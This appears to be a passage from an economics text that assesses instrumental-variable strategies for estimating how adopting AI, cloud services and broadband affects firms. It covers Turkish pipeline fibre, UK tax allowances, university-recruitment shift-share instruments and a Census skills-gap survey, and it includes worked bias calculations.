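The other assumption allows the shares to be related to other influences on the outcome. Car towns may have been in decline anyway, as long as industries with fast robot growth were not generally concentrated in declining places. If each area's shares add up to one, the a_i add up to zero. When there are many industries and their growth is unrelated to the a_i, the sum of each a_i times its industry's growth is therefore close to zero. Two industries are too few for this averaging to work, so the researcher must show that there are many separate shocks and that no small group of industries dominates. Industries with large shocks should also resemble the others in features such as import competition. The standard errors must account for areas with similar industries receiving the same shocks, because a thousand areas exposed to 19 industries do not provide a thousand independent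 observations. If the shares cover only part of the economy, such as manufacturing, the regression also needs a control for their total.

Acemoglu and Restrepo offer evidence on both the shares and the shocks. For the shares, they found that employment and wage trends between 1970 and 1990 were no different in areas more exposed to robots. For the shocks, they acknowledge that something else, such as imports from China, could have hit the same industries in every rich country and led them all to automate. They respond that industries that adopted more robots were not much more exposed to Chinese or Mexican imports, offshoring or investment in IT. They also attribute much of Europe's lead in robots to its faster ageing, a cause outside American industry.

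The argument from many shocks is still weak here, because there are only 19 industries and car makers own 38% of the robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the car industry does not drive their results, which helps, but the design depends heavily on the history of a few kinds of place. In their main estimate, one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%. After allowing for cheaper goods and other gains elsewhere in the country, they estimate that the national declines were about 0.2 points and 0.42%.

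### Why AI adoption is harder to date

Researchers could identify each of these technologies and date its adoption, so they could check whether adoption rose when the instrument changed. Statistics Norway asked a sample of firms every year whether they had a broadband subscription. British firms reported their spending on hardware and software each quarter. Robot suppliers reported robot numbers by country and, in most cases, by industry.

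Some firms buy AI as a subscription with a start date. But suppliers also add AI features to office, accounting and customer-service software that firms already use. A firm can then start using AI without any manager deciding to adopt it, and its purchase records show only a renewal. Firms that use free open-weight models have no invoice for them. Purchase data therefore miss many adopters, which inflates the estimated effect of adoption.

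Bundling also threatens the exclusion restriction. If a subsidy leads firms to buy a new accounting package that includes AI, the estimated effect of AI also includes gains from the package's other features, such as faster invoicing, and the two can't be separated in the data. A subsidy for equipment may even reduce AI use, since many firms rent AI over the internet. DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues (2024) found that a UK tax incentive for capital investment increased spending on IT but slowed the adoption of AI.

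The suppliers' updates could also provide an instrument. A researcher could use a shift-share design that combines a firm's earlier reliance on each supplier with the date when that supplier switched on its AI features. Because a few large suppliers dominate business software, the researcher would not have many independent shocks to rely on. The design would instead depend on these earlier shares of reliance, so the researcher would have to show that firms that had chosen different suppliers were otherwise on the same performance trend.

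## Cloud, broadband and tax incentives as instruments

Most firms that use AI rent it over the internet, so fast connections and cheap cloud services make adoption easier. Cloud computing means paying a provider for storage, processing and software as needed instead of buying servers. Among Danish firms, Pulito and colleagues found that digital infrastructure, like firm size, predicted the adoption of most kinds of AI. Governments often change the cost of connections and computing by laying cables, granting tax relief or subsidising software, for reasons that may have nothing to do with which firms want AI. These policies are therefore candidate instruments.

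But firms use broadband and cloud services for much besides AI. Bencivelli, Formai and colleagues (2025) found in *Embracing the Digital Transition* that over 50% of Italian firms with at least 20 employees used cloud services in early 2024, while 13% used AI, so at least 37% used the cloud without AI. Any policy that spreads the cloud will also affect the performance of firms like these, which violates the exclusion restriction.

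### Fibre along Turkey's gas pipelines

Bilgin and Ottaviano (2026), in *AI unbound*, applied this idea to AI, using administrative records and a nationally representative survey of Turkish enterprises from 2021 to 2024. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so their data cover both predictive and generative AI. Large firms were more likely to use AI, as were firms in regions with fast broadband or nearby data centres.

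Bilgin and Ottaviano base their instrument on the gradual expansion of the national gas pipeline network. Fibre-optic cable runs alongside the pipes, so a pipeline also brings faster internet. They argue that pipeline routes depend on energy needs rather than demand for digital services. They compared the change in AI adoption where connectivity improved with the change elsewhere. Better connectivity significantly raised adoption, especially of software-intensive AI and among small and medium-sized firms. Their instrumental-variable estimates indicate that the extra adoption raised labour productivity and export intensity, and shifted firms' workforces towards information and communication technology roles.

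The first stage in such a study cannot be large, because few Turkish firms use AI. In 2024, 3.5% of enterprises with 10 to 49 employees used it, compared with more than 22% of those with 250 or more, according to official figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *Some 4.4 percent of Turkish enterprises uses AI technology*. If half of the small enterprises had good connections and none of the others used AI, the gap in adoption between the two halves would be only 7 percentage points, and the true first stage is almost certainly smaller. If fibre also raised log productivity by 0.01 through a channel other than AI, that 0.01 would be divided by the first stage, adding 0.14 to the estimated effect of AI with a first stage of 7 points and 0.50 with a first stage of 2 points.

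The survey figures are also noisy. Turkish Minute's *One in five people in Turkey now use AI, official data show* reports that measured AI use fell from 5.5% of enterprises in 2023 to 4.4% in 2024, then rose to 7.5% in 2025. It is unlikely that a fifth of adopters gave up AI in 2024, so some of the fall probably reflects who answered the survey and how they understood the question. Any adopters the survey misses inflate the estimated effect of AI.

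### What else the Turkish fibre changed

*Breaking Invisible Barriers* (Demir, Javorcik and Panigrahi, 2026) studies the fibre along the same pipeline network in the years before AI spread. It relies on a 2011 reform that gave private internet providers access to the cables that BOTAS, the state pipeline company, had installed to monitor its pipelines. Providers could then extend the network more cheaply in provinces close to the pipelines, so the instrument is each province's distance from the network as it stood in 2011. Its first-stage F-statistic is about 162.

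When the fibre connection between two provinces improved by 10%, firms increased the share of inputs they bought from the other province by about 4.3% and the number of suppliers they used there by about 2.6%. They also bought less through wholesalers. Using a model of trade between provinces, Demir and colleagues estimated that the fibre expansion raised real income in the median province by about 2.5% between 2012 and 2019, or 0.36% a year. AI could hardly have produced these gains, because only 2.7% of Turkish businesses used it even in 2021.

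In *Do Investments in Digital Infrastructure Improve Employment Outcomes?*, Demir and Grover (2026) used a similar distance instrument and records of all formal private-sector workers from 2012 to 2019. Better fibre connections raised formal employment and wages, mostly in jobs that people can do from home. Many of the workers who moved into these jobs were women, and most of the wage gains went to highly skilled workers. If some firms hired workers they could not have hired before, their output per worker could rise without any AI.

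Better broadband could also explain the other outcomes in the AI study. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development reported in *Digital Infrastructure and Firms' Performance* that Turkish firms with better broadband were more likely to export and to introduce new products. Demir and colleagues found that firms with better connections bought more from ICT industries, so these firms may also have needed more ICT staff.

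If the areas Bilgin and Ottaviano compare had received fibre long before 2021, firms could already have made these adjustments, and the estimates would be protected. But their instrument relies on areas where connectivity improved during the study, and firms there would have gained access to new suppliers, remote workers and AI at the same time. Using distance from the old pipelines would not help either, because Demir and colleagues found that its effect was strongest in 2012 and 2013 and had almost disappeared by 2018, as fibre reached the more distant provinces.

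New pipelines raise a further problem because they also carry gas. A factory that switches from a more expensive fuel to gas can cut its costs and export more, whether or not it uses AI. A researcher could check for this by dropping energy-intensive industries, or by comparing pipelines that carry fibre with any that do not. Demir and colleagues studied trade between pairs of provinces, so they could control for everything that happened in a province in a given year, including new energy projects. If the instrument in a study of AI adoption has only one value per province and year, the same controls would absorb it completely.

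### A tax allowance that slowed AI adoption

DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues studied the UK's Annual Investment Allowance, a tax incentive that slowed firms' adoption of AI, in *Do Capital Incentives Distort Technology Diffusion?* The allowance started in April 2008 and lets firms deduct spending on machinery, vehicles and computers from their taxable profit, up to a ceiling that was £50,000 at first and has since been as low as £25,000 and as high as £1 million. It does not cover cloud services.

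A firm's incentive depended on how much it already invested. The £50,000 ceiling gave a firm that invested £75,000 a year no reason to invest more, because its next pound was already over the limit. When the ceiling rose to £100,000, its next pound of investment became cheaper. DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues classified firms by their average investment in 2005 and 2006, before the government announced the allowance, so that firms could not change groups by adjusting their spending. They then compared changes in firms with the incentive and firms without it:

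| Outcome | Effect of the allowance | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | +62% | 2007–2013 |
| Use of cloud services | −16.5 percentage points | 2007–2013 |
| Use of big data analytics | −18.2 percentage points | 2007–2019 |
| Use of AI | −2.7 percentage points | 2007–2019 |

The first stage for AI is negative because the allowance made owning equipment cheaper relative to renting it. Firms bought more of their own hardware and software and used the cloud less, especially for storing files and hosting databases. AI and big data analytics often need large amounts of computing power for short periods, which is easier to rent than to own, so firms that had invested in their own equipment were less likely to use either technology. The effect on cloud use was largest among firms with fewer than 50 employees, at about 37 points. *Capital incentive policies in the age of cloud computing*,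 an OECD working paper, reports the same pattern for cloud use in both Germany and the UK.

An instrument can be valid with a negative first stage. If the allowance affected performance only by discouraging AI, and AI helps firms, the reduced form and the first stage would both be negative and their ratio would be positive. The compliers would be firms that would use AI only without the allowance. Monotonicity would require that the allowance lead no firm to adopt AI, which is doubtful because some firms may have run AI on the servers they bought.

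The first stage for AI is also weak. The estimate of −2.7 points has a standard error of 1.1 points, which implies an F-statistic of about 6, below the traditional threshold of 10. Independence is questionable too, because firms that invested little before 2007 tended to be small, and small firms adopt new technology more slowly. When DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues allowed firms of different sizes to follow different trends, the effect on cloud use shrank from −16.5 to −9 points. They report this check for cloud use but not for AI, so the effect on AI could shrink as well.

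They studied the spread of technology and did not use the allowance to estimate AI's effect on performance. If someone did, the exclusion restriction would clearly fail. Firms bought extra machines and vehicles, and these raise output directly. Suppose the extra equipment raised log productivity by 0.01 and AI truly raised it by 0.10 among compliers. The reduced form would be

0.01 + (−0.027 × 0.10) = 0.0073

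Dividing by the first stage of −0.027 gives −0.27, so AI would appear to cut productivity by about a quarter when it actually raised productivity by about 10%. If cloud services and data analytics help firms, losing them biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because their absence lowers the reduced form. The direction of the total bias is therefore unknown.

### Fibre and the cloud in the UK

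In *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (2025), DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis also estimated the effect of the cloud itself, following 8,251 British firms using data from 2008, 2013 and 2015. Their treatment is the use of any of seven cloud services, from email to databases.

One instrument is the arrival of fibre at a firm's telephone exchange, and another is the interaction of that arrival with the firm's distance from the exchange. Distance matters because fibre speeds fall quickly along the last stretch of copper wire. The connection runs at about 80 megabits per second 200 metres from the street cabinet where the fibre ends, but at about 17 at 2,000 metres. Beyond about 1,000 metres, fibre is hardly faster than the older broadband. Exchange locations often date back decades, so firms did not choose their distance with fibre in mind.

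Fibre at the exchange raised cloud adoption by 10.3 percentage points for a firm right next to the exchange, and the effect fell by 2.6 points with each kilometre of distance. The cluster-robust F-statistic was 25 for all firms and about 13 when the researchers estimated separate effects for young firms (at most 10 years old in 2008) and older firms.

| Effect of cloud adoption on | OLS | Instrumental variables |
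|---|---|---|
| Log sales per worker, all firms | 0.132 | 0.648 |
| Log sales per worker, young firms | 0.211 | 0.831 |
| Log sales per worker, older firms | 0.112 | 0.638 |
| Log employment, young firms | 0.353 | 0.938 |
| Log employment, older firms | 0.012 | 0.133 |

For older firms, neither employment estimate is statistically different from zero. The instrumental-variable estimate for all firms implies that cloud adoption raised sales per worker by about 91%, although the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 14% to more than 200%. DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis suggest that fibre led firms with unusually large gains to adopt, and note that young firms responded more strongly to it. But the estimate for older firms is also more than five times the OLS figure, so the difference between young and older firms cannot fully explain why the instrumental-variable estimates are larger.

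A direct effect of fibre could also explain the gap. If the true effect of the cloud were the OLS figure of 0.132, fibre would have to raise log sales per worker by about 0.05 other than through the cloud, since (0.648 − 0.132) × 0.103 = 0.053. That would be a large effect for a faster connection. *Broadband infrastructure, ICT use and firm performance* (2018), by the same three economists, found that the previous generation of broadband in the UK affected firms' size but not their productivity.

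Three kinds of evidence support the exclusion restriction. Firms' employment, sales and productivity showed no unusual trends before fibre arrived. Employment grew afterwards only among firms within a kilometre of the exchange, where fibre was much faster than the old connection. The instruments also did not predict online sales, data sharing with suppliers or the use of business-planning software. This evidence rules out many other channels, but not video calls or remote working, which also need fast uploads.

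The same fibre would be harder to defend as an instrument for AI, because it would also affect sales per worker through the cloud. Fibre raises cloud adoption by about 0.103, and the cautious OLS estimate of the cloud's effect on log sales per worker is 0.132, so the cloud alone adds 0.103 × 0.132 = 0.014. If fibre also raised AI adoption by 3 percentage points, a researcher who credited AI with the whole gain would overstate its effect by 0.014 / 0.03, or about 0.45 log points. With the instrumental-variable estimate for the cloud, the overstatement would be 2.2 log points, equivalent to a ninefold rise in sales per worker.

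### Subsidising cloud services directly

A subsidy for cloud services would avoid two problems of the UK allowance. It would make AI cheaper to use, so the first stage should be positive, and it would not pay for vans or machine tools. But the cloud's own effect on performance would still be part of the estimate. In general, this part of the bias is

bias = effect of the cloud without AI × (first stage for the cloud / first stage for AI)

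If a voucher raised cloud use by 20 percentage points and AI use by 4, the ratio would be 5. If cloud use itself raised log productivity by just 0.02, the estimated effect of AI would be too high by 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. A ratio of 5 is plausible, since the UK allowance changed cloud use about six times as much as AI use.

Vouchers would also go to firms that already pay for cloud services, and in Italy more than half of firms with at least 20 employees do. These firms could spend the savings on anything, and some would use the AI they already had more intensively. Both responses would raise the reduced form without adding adopters to the first stage.

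Low take-up is another risk. A UK government evidence review reports that Help to Grow: Digital, a scheme encouraging small and medium-sized firms to adopt technology, closed after poor take-up. If 5% of eligible firms used a voucher and a fifth of those adopted AI because of it, eligibility would raise AI adoption by only one percentage point.

### Separating AI from the connection

Controlling for each firm's internet speed or cloud use would not solve the problem. The instrument affects both, so controlling for them brings back some of the selection bias that the instrument had removed.

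A better approach is to compare firms in the same area that differ in how useful AI is to them. The instrument is then the combination of a good connection and high suitability for AI, and separate controls account for the general effects of the connection and of suitability. In this invented example, half the firms have many tasks that AI can do and half have few:

| | AI adoption, connected areas | AI adoption, other areas | Difference in adoption | Difference in log productivity |
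|---|---|---|---|---|
| High suitability | 12% | 5% | 7 points | 0.025 |
| Low suitability | 4% | 2% | 2 points | 0.015 |
| High minus low | | | 5 points | 0.010 |

If the researcher ignored suitability, the first stage would be 4.5 percentage points and the reduced form 0.020, so the estimate would be 0.44. Comparing the two groups gives 0.010 / 0.05 = 0.20. The first estimate is larger because the connection raised log productivity by 0.011 at every firm for reasons unrelated to AI, and comparing the groups removes that effect.

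This design only works if fibre's other benefits are the same for high- and low-suitability firms. Demir and Grover's results cast doubt on this, because jobs that people can do from home are often office jobs, which also suit AI. If remote working raised log productivity by 0.005 more at high-suitability firms, the estimate would rise from 0.20 to 0.30. Researchers should therefore choose a measure of suitability that differs as much as possible from the ability to work remotely, and check whether fibre already helped high-suitability firms more before generative AI arrived. In a companion paper, *Skills, Not Scale* (2026), Bilgin and Ottaviano found that high-skill firms increased their use of generative AI more than others after ChatGPT's release, while firm size mattered little. Workforce skills measured before the release could therefore serve as a measure of suitability, although skilled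 firms may also gain more from broadband itself.

Researchers can also look for a direct effect among firms that do not use AI, much as the study of Norwegian broadband did among firms that had not subscribed. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) applies this check to a different instrument, the number of AI policies in a Chinese firm's province. Where adoption is low, as in Turkey, the check can include almost all firms. But the firms without AI in unconnected areas include the compliers, which may be better run than the rest. If 3 of every 97 such firms are compliers and their log productivity is 0.30 higher, they raise the group's average by about 0.009, which could hide a positive direct effect of fibre of about 1%.

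Eligibility thresholds can help with independence. If a government offered an AI subsidy only to firms below a certain size, researchers could compare firms just below and just above the limit, as with the earlier UK tax relief for computers. The subsidy would need to cover only AI services, since the estimate would otherwise include the effects of other purchases. Researchers would also need to check that no other policy uses the same limit. In 2008, for example, a change in the European Union's definition of small and medium-sized firms altered which UK firms qualified for research tax relief, and DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues had to check that this did not explain their results. They also decided against comparing firms close to the investment ceiling, because that would have missed the firms far below it, which had the strongest incentive to invest.

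With two instruments that affect the cloud and AI in different proportions, a researcher could estimate both effects at once. Suppose fibre raises cloud use by 10 points and AI use by 3, while a voucher for AI services raises them by 1 and 6. If fibre raises log productivity by 0.011 and the voucher raises it by 0.0125, the effects of the cloud (c) and AI (a) solve

0.10c + 0.03a = 0.011
0.01c + 0.06a = 0.0125

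The solution is c = 0.05 and a = 0.20. Using fibre alone and ignoring the cloud would have given 0.011 / 0.03 = 0.37 for AI. The two-instrument method still assumes that fibre affects firm performance only through the cloud and AI. It also assumes that the cloud and AI have the same effects on the firms that respond to each instrument, which is unlikely if those that respond to fibre are mainly small and those that respond to vouchers mainly have technical staff already.

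Without a second instrument, a researcher can treat the cloud and AI as one bundle and estimate the effect of adopting the bundle. The cloud then no longer violates the exclusion restriction, but new suppliers and remote working still do. The researcher can instead report only the reduced form, the effect of the fibre or subsidy on firms' performance, which requires independence but not the exclusion restriction. That estimate may be enough for a government deciding whether to extend a fibre network, but a firm that already has fibre and cloud services cannot use it to decide whether to pay for AI.

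## The supply of AI skills as an instrument

People trained in AI are a narrower input than a fibre line, which helps a firm do many things besides use AI. Before language models, a firm that wanted to use AI usually needed staff who could build and maintain the systems, and such people were scarce. Anything that made AI specialists easier for some firms to hire, for reasons unrelated to those firms' prospects, is therefore a candidate instrument. Two groups of researchers have based instruments on the universities where firms traditionally recruit. McElheran and colleagues, whose data mainly concern predictive AI, used plant managers' reports of a skills gap.

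### Recruiting from universities with strong AI research

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, studied US listed companies outside the technology sector between 2010 and 2018. They measured adoption by the share of employees whose resumes show AI work. Across all listed companies, this share reached only 0.29% in 2018, and the median company's share did not rise after 2010.

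The instrument relies on timing. Universities had done AI research for decades, but companies became widely interested in it only from about 2012, after image recognition became much more accurate. A retailer that recruited engineers from Carnegie Mellon in 2010 therefore probably did so because of its location or its managers' old university ties. When demand for AI staff rose, that retailer could find them more easily than one that recruited from universities with less AI research.

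Babina and colleagues built the instrument in three steps:

1. They counted the AI researchers at each US research university from its publications. A university was "AI-strong" if it ranked in the top 5% on that count in any year from 2005 to 2009. A second rule admitted smaller technical colleges where AI researchers made up a large share of the faculty.
2. From resumes, they calculated what share of each firm's STEM staff (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in 2010 had graduated from each university.
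3. For each firm, they added up the shares that belonged to AI-strong universities.

In symbols, the instrument for firm i is

z_i = Σ_u s_iu × A_u

where s_iu is the share of the firm's STEM staff who graduated from university u, and A_u is 1 for an AI-strong university and 0 for any other. If 15% of a firm's STEM staff came from Carnegie Mellon, 10% from the University of Illinois and the rest from universities that were not AI-strong, its score is 0.25. This is a shift-share instrument whose common shock takes only two values.

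Firms differ in where they recruit. The average firm hired 44% of its new graduates from five universities, and a firm's university ties before 2010 predicted where it later found AI staff. In 2012, the share of new graduates who went into AI jobs was below 0.5% at both AI-strong universities and others. As expected, by 2018 it had tripled to about 1.5% at AI-strong universities but was still under 0.5% elsewhere.

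In the first stage, firms with a score one standard deviation higher increased their share of AI staff by 0.464 standard deviations more, and the F-statistic was 18.7. The next table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of AI staff on firms' growth over the eight years.

| Change in log | OLS | Instrument, no state controls | Instrument, with state controls |
|---|---|---|---|
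| Sales | 0.195 | 0.467 | 0.317 |
| Employment | 0.181 | 0.584 | 0.330 |
| Market value | 0.223 | 0.470 | 0.360 |

With all the controls, the instrumental-variable estimate is a rise in sales of about 32%, compared with 19.5% in OLS. The 95% confidence interval, about 2% to 61%, easily includes the OLS figure, and Babina and colleagues say the two estimates are not statistically different. They suggest that errors in measuring AI staff, or a tendency for firms with weaker growth prospects to invest in AI, could have lowered the OLS estimate.

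They also warn against reading the estimate as the return to hiring AI staff and changing nothing else. The estimate also includes the contribution of the other workers that firms hired and the equipment they bought to make new products as they grew with AI.

### Better graduates and better locations

The main threat to the exclusion restriction is that AI-strong universities may also produce better graduates in other fields. A firm that recruits at Stanford gets good engineers, accountants and managers as well as AI specialists, and any of them could help it grow.

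Babina and colleagues respond by controlling for each firm's ties to universities strong in other computer science research and its ties to the ten universities that *U.S. News & World Report* ranked highest. The estimates therefore compare firms with similar ties on both counts but different ties to AI research. Prestige and AI strength overlap only partly, since half of the top 20 universities in that ranking were AI-strong.

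Between 2000 and 2008, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.032 less growth in log sales (standard error 0.040), which rules out an advantage of more than about 0.05. After 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 0.464 × 0.317 = 0.147 more growth. A permanent advantage, such as better managers from better universities, should have raised growth in both periods. High-scoring firms also do not seem to have been preparing for AI, because they did not increase the share of new graduates they hired from AI-strong universities between 2005 and 2010. Leaving out Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Illinois one at a time made no difference to the results.

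These checks are less able to rule out an advantage that became more valuable after 2012. Universities with strong AI research also produced software engineers, statisticians and data analysts, and firms found new uses for them in the same years. The two extra controls only partly account for this supply of graduates. The top-ten list leaves out Carnegie Mellon and Illinois. The computer science control measures what professors published before 2010, which may be only weakly related to how many good programmers graduated in 2015.

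A small direct effect would be enough to explain the whole gap between the instrument's estimate and the OLS estimate. It would have to raise log sales by (0.317 − 0.195) × 0.464 = 0.057 over eight years, or about 0.7% a year, for a firm one standard deviation higher on the score. Generally better recruits could easily have an effect of that size. Explaining the entire estimate would take 0.147, or about 1.8% a year, which is much less plausible.

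In their OLS regressions, Babina and colleagues controlled for firms' demand for other IT and data skills, and the estimate for AI barely changed. Those controls would be risky alongside the instrument, because a firm's university ties can also affect its hiring of programmers. A researcher could instead control for each firm's ties to universities whose output of software graduates without AI training grew quickly after 2012. This would measure the supply of software skills outside the firm, as the instrument does for AI skills.

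Location is a related problem. Firms hired 38% of their new graduates from universities in their home state, so a firm's score partly reflects where it is. Adding state controls cut the sales estimate by about a third and the employment estimate by more than 40%, with almost the same firms in the sample. State controls don't account for differences between cities in the same state, such as Pittsburgh and Philadelphia. The regressions also control for local wages and education in 2010, but those controls would miss a boom in one city that began later.

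Babina and colleagues also rebuilt the instrument from the universities of employees without STEM degrees and got similar estimates, with a slightly weaker first stage. This makes it less likely that programming jobs created firms' ties to universities. But better graduates of every kind, or a thriving city, would produce the same result.

### Growth without a gain in productivity

The instrumental-variable estimates are 0.317 for log sales and 0.330 for log employment. The implied effect on log sales per worker is the difference, −0.013, or roughly zero. Babina and colleagues report no significant effect on sales per worker or total factor productivity, with or without the instrument. Operating costs rose about as fast as sales.

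The extra sales seem to have come from new products. In the IV regressions, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of AI staff increased log trademarks by 0.648 and log product patents by 0.430, though the patent estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Patents on production processes did not increase. In OLS regressions, a one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with 0.204 more growth in log sales among the largest third of firms, but almost no extra growth among the smallest third.

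A firm's growth can also reduce its rivals' sales, and an instrument based on scarce workers makes this more likely. When a connected firm hires an AI graduate, an unconnected competitor cannot hire the same person. If the first firm gains 0.10 in log sales and the second loses 0.05, comparing them gives an estimate of 0.15. Babina and colleagues found that whole industries with more AI staff also grew faster, which suggests that rivals' losses did not cancel the gains. But that comparison uses no instrument, and AI may have spread fastest in industries that were growing anyway.

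These results cover the first years of commercial AI. In the later study of listed companies from 2018 to 2024, Babina and her co-authors did link AI investment to faster productivity growth, so the earlier results may show no such link because firms had not yet learned to use AI efficiently.

### Following graduates into AI jobs

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, adapted this design to US listed companies from 2014 to 2023. They searched resumes for people who build AI systems for their employers and used a language model to extract what each system did, such as forecasting fraud in car loans. They measure adoption as the logarithm of one plus the number of AI applications found this way. This measure misses AI that a firm buys ready-made.

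One instrument uses the careers of a university's graduates instead of its professors' publications. For each firm, it multiplies the share of staff who came from each university in 2005–2009 by the share of that university's graduates at all other firms who were building AI systems in a given year. The sum over universities is the predicted chance that one of the firm's employees is an AI specialist. The calculation excludes the firm's own employees so that its AI hiring doesn't help predict itself.

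Two hypothetical firms have 10,000 employees each, and 2% of university A's graduates and 0.5% of university B's work in AI. The first firm drew 60% of its staff from A and 40% from B, so its predicted share of AI specialists is 1.4%, or 140 people. The second drew 10% from A and 90% from B, so its predicted share is 0.65%, or 65 people. The instrument is the logarithm of one plus the predicted number of specialists.

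The predicted number of specialists depends on the firm's current size, so it rises automatically as the firm grows. Hampole and colleagues control for the logarithm of employment, which removes the problem almost completely when the predicted number is large. For a small firm with one or two predicted specialists, adding one before taking the logarithm means the result is no longer linear in log employment, so some of the effect of size can remain.

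Hampole and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in AI adoption increased growth over the next five years by 9.7 percentage points for revenue, 7.5 for total factor productivity and 6.8 for employment. The instrumental-variable estimates were about 30% larger than the OLS estimates. They attribute the gap to selection, since large, profitable firms adopt more AI and usually grow more slowly.

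The productivity gain contrasts with the earlier study's estimate of zero. The later study covers several more years of AI use and includes technology companies. It also compares a firm's AI applications in one year with its growth over the next five, while Babina and colleagues compared the growth of AI staff and of sales over the same eight years. Any of these differences could matter, and the published estimates do not show which one does.

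To address the worry about prestige, Hampole and colleagues dropped the 50 universities with the most graduates in AI jobs, and the effects persisted. Location remains a problem. In their own example of two custodian banks, BNY Mellon recruited mainly in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, while State Street recruited mainly in Massachusetts and the rest of New England, so comparing the banks also compares two regional economies. The main regressions control for industry trends, size and past growth but not for state. If state controls reduced these estimates by as much as they reduced the sales estimate of Babina and colleagues, the revenue effect would fall from 9.7 to about 6.6 points.

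### Which jobs shrink when a firm adopts AI

Hampole and colleagues mainly studied the demand for different occupations. They compared the text of each AI application with official descriptions of the tasks in each job, and treated a task as exposed if the two were similar enough. For each occupation in each firm, they then calculated the average exposure of its tasks and the concentration of that exposure, which is high when AI strongly affects a few tasks and does not affect the others.

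Concentration matters because people can move their effort to other tasks. A chatbot that handles most of a customer service agent's work reduces the need for agents. Software that files expense reports removes one of an analyst's chores and leaves more time for analysis, so the firm may want more analysts.

Firms may aim AI at jobs that are hard to fill, so the researchers also needed an instrument for exposure. They combined the AI adoption predicted by a firm's university ties with the same occupation's exposure to AI applications at other firms. The following table shows how a one-standard-deviation increase in each variable affects employment in an occupation over five years. The ranges cover regressions with different controls.

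| | OLS | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure of the occupation's tasks | −5.7% to −8.7% | −10.4% to −15.6% |
| Concentration of exposure in a few tasks | +1.3% to +1.9% | +7.5% to +9.1% |
| The firm's overall AI adoption | +10% to +11% | almost +20% |

Researchers can estimate the first two effects by comparing occupations within the same firm and year. This removes the influence of anything that lifts the whole firm, such as better recruits or a booming city. The evidence that AI shifts work between occupations is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes firms grow. The remaining risk is that ordinary software replaces the same occupations and that firms with ties to technical universities adopt it sooner.

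The third effect lacks this protection because it compares different firms, and it matters a great deal for the overall conclusion. Within firms, employment in highly exposed occupations near the top of the pay scale fell by about 3.1% relative to the lowest-paid, least exposed ones. Once Hampole and colleagues allowed for the faster growth of AI-adopting firms, which employ more people in exposed jobs, the highly paid occupations slightly increased their share of total employment. If better recruits or regional booms explain part of that faster growth, AI did less to offset the losses.

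### A skills gap that managers report

University ties are useful for studying large listed companies, because many of their employees' resumes are online. McElheran and colleagues instead used answers to the Census Bureau's 2021 survey from about 28,500 manufacturing plants, which had 170 employees on average. The survey asked what had prevented or delayed the use of AI. Their instrument equals 0 if the manager named a lack of AI expertise at the plant, and 1 otherwise.

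The researchers argue that AI expertise is separate from the ability to run a factory. Most plant managers had been in their jobs for more than five years, so their employers had probably not chosen them for their knowledge of AI. The researchers also controlled for the share of employees with degrees, management practices and other digital technology.

Plants that reported no expertise gap scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the index of AI use, and their log value added per worker was 0.064 lower. Dividing the second difference by the first gives an instrumental-variable estimate of about −0.77. With the plant's capital as an additional control, the estimate for total factor productivity is −0.587, which means that a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use lowered productivity by about 44%. The OLS estimate was a loss of 1.3%.

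The instrument gives similarly large estimates for other outcomes. Profits fell by $11.3 million, roughly the average plant's entire profit, and employment fell by about 43%. All these figures are for a change in AI use twelve times as large as the one associated with the instrument, so they extrapolate far beyond what happened at the plants.

### Who reports no expertise gap

The survey responses add up to almost 100%, which suggests that each manager gave one answer. The right-hand column below breaks down the 88% of plants whose managers did not name expertise.

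| Answer | Share of all plants | Share of plants reporting no expertise gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 43.2% | 49% |
| No use for AI in the business | 28.4% | 32% |
| Lack of expertise | 12.3% | none |
| Employees' attitudes | 9.4% | 11% |
| No barrier, AI widely used | 5.5% | 6% |
| Uncertainty about regulation | 1.0% | 1% |

In an earlier draft, McElheran and colleagues said that a plant that reports no expertise gap either has the expertise or can adopt AI without in-house expertise. The table suggests many of these plants fit neither description. About four in five of them named cost or the lack of a use for AI. Such a plant may have no AI expertise because it never got far enough to need any. A manager who names expertise has presumably already found a use for AI and a way to pay for it.

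This threatens independence, because the answers may reflect how well the plant was doing. Plants that cannot afford AI may be short of money because they are unproductive. Suppose that AI had no effect on any plant and that, with the same controls, plants held back by cost had log value added per worker 0.13 lower than all other plants. The group without an expertise gap would then be less productive by 0.49 × 0.13 = 0.064, which matches the difference in the data.

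McElheran and colleagues worried that a lack of AI expertise might signal a generally less capable plant, in which case plants without this gap would be more productive. They point out that these plants were less productive. This answers their worry, but a shortage of money would also produce a negative difference. They also ran placebo tests on groups of plants where the instrument did not affect AI use.

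Another problem is reverse causation among the 6% of plants whose managers said that AI was already widely used. These managers saw no barrier to AI because their plants had already adopted it. Their plants scored about 0.60 standard deviations higher on the AI index than other plants, so they contribute roughly 0.06 × 0.60 = 0.036 to the first stage of 0.083. They could therefore account for over 40% of the instrument's apparent effect on adoption.

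If each manager could give only one answer, adding separate controls for cost, lack of use, attitudes and regulation would not help, because it would leave a comparison between plants that lack expertise and plants where AI is already widespread. A better survey would ask every manager, before adoption, whether the plant had anyone who could run an AI project, with separate questions about money and possible uses.

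Because the first stage is only 0.083, even a modest productivity difference unrelated to AI could greatly change the estimate. If total factor productivity were about 4.7% lower at plants without an expertise gap for reasons unrelated to AI, the true effect of AI would be a 1.3% loss, as in the OLS estimate, rather than a 44% loss.

### How McElheran and colleagues read their estimate

McElheran and colleagues say they aimed to "add to a collage of evidence" rather than produce a definitive causal estimate. They interpret the 44% loss as a local average treatment effect for marginal adopters, whose use of AI depended on the expertise available at the plant. They do not expect this estimate to apply to digitally advanced businesses that would have adopted AI anyway. They stress that new technology usually benefits a business only after it reorganises around the technology, so plants that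 adopt without preparing may suffer large losses at first.

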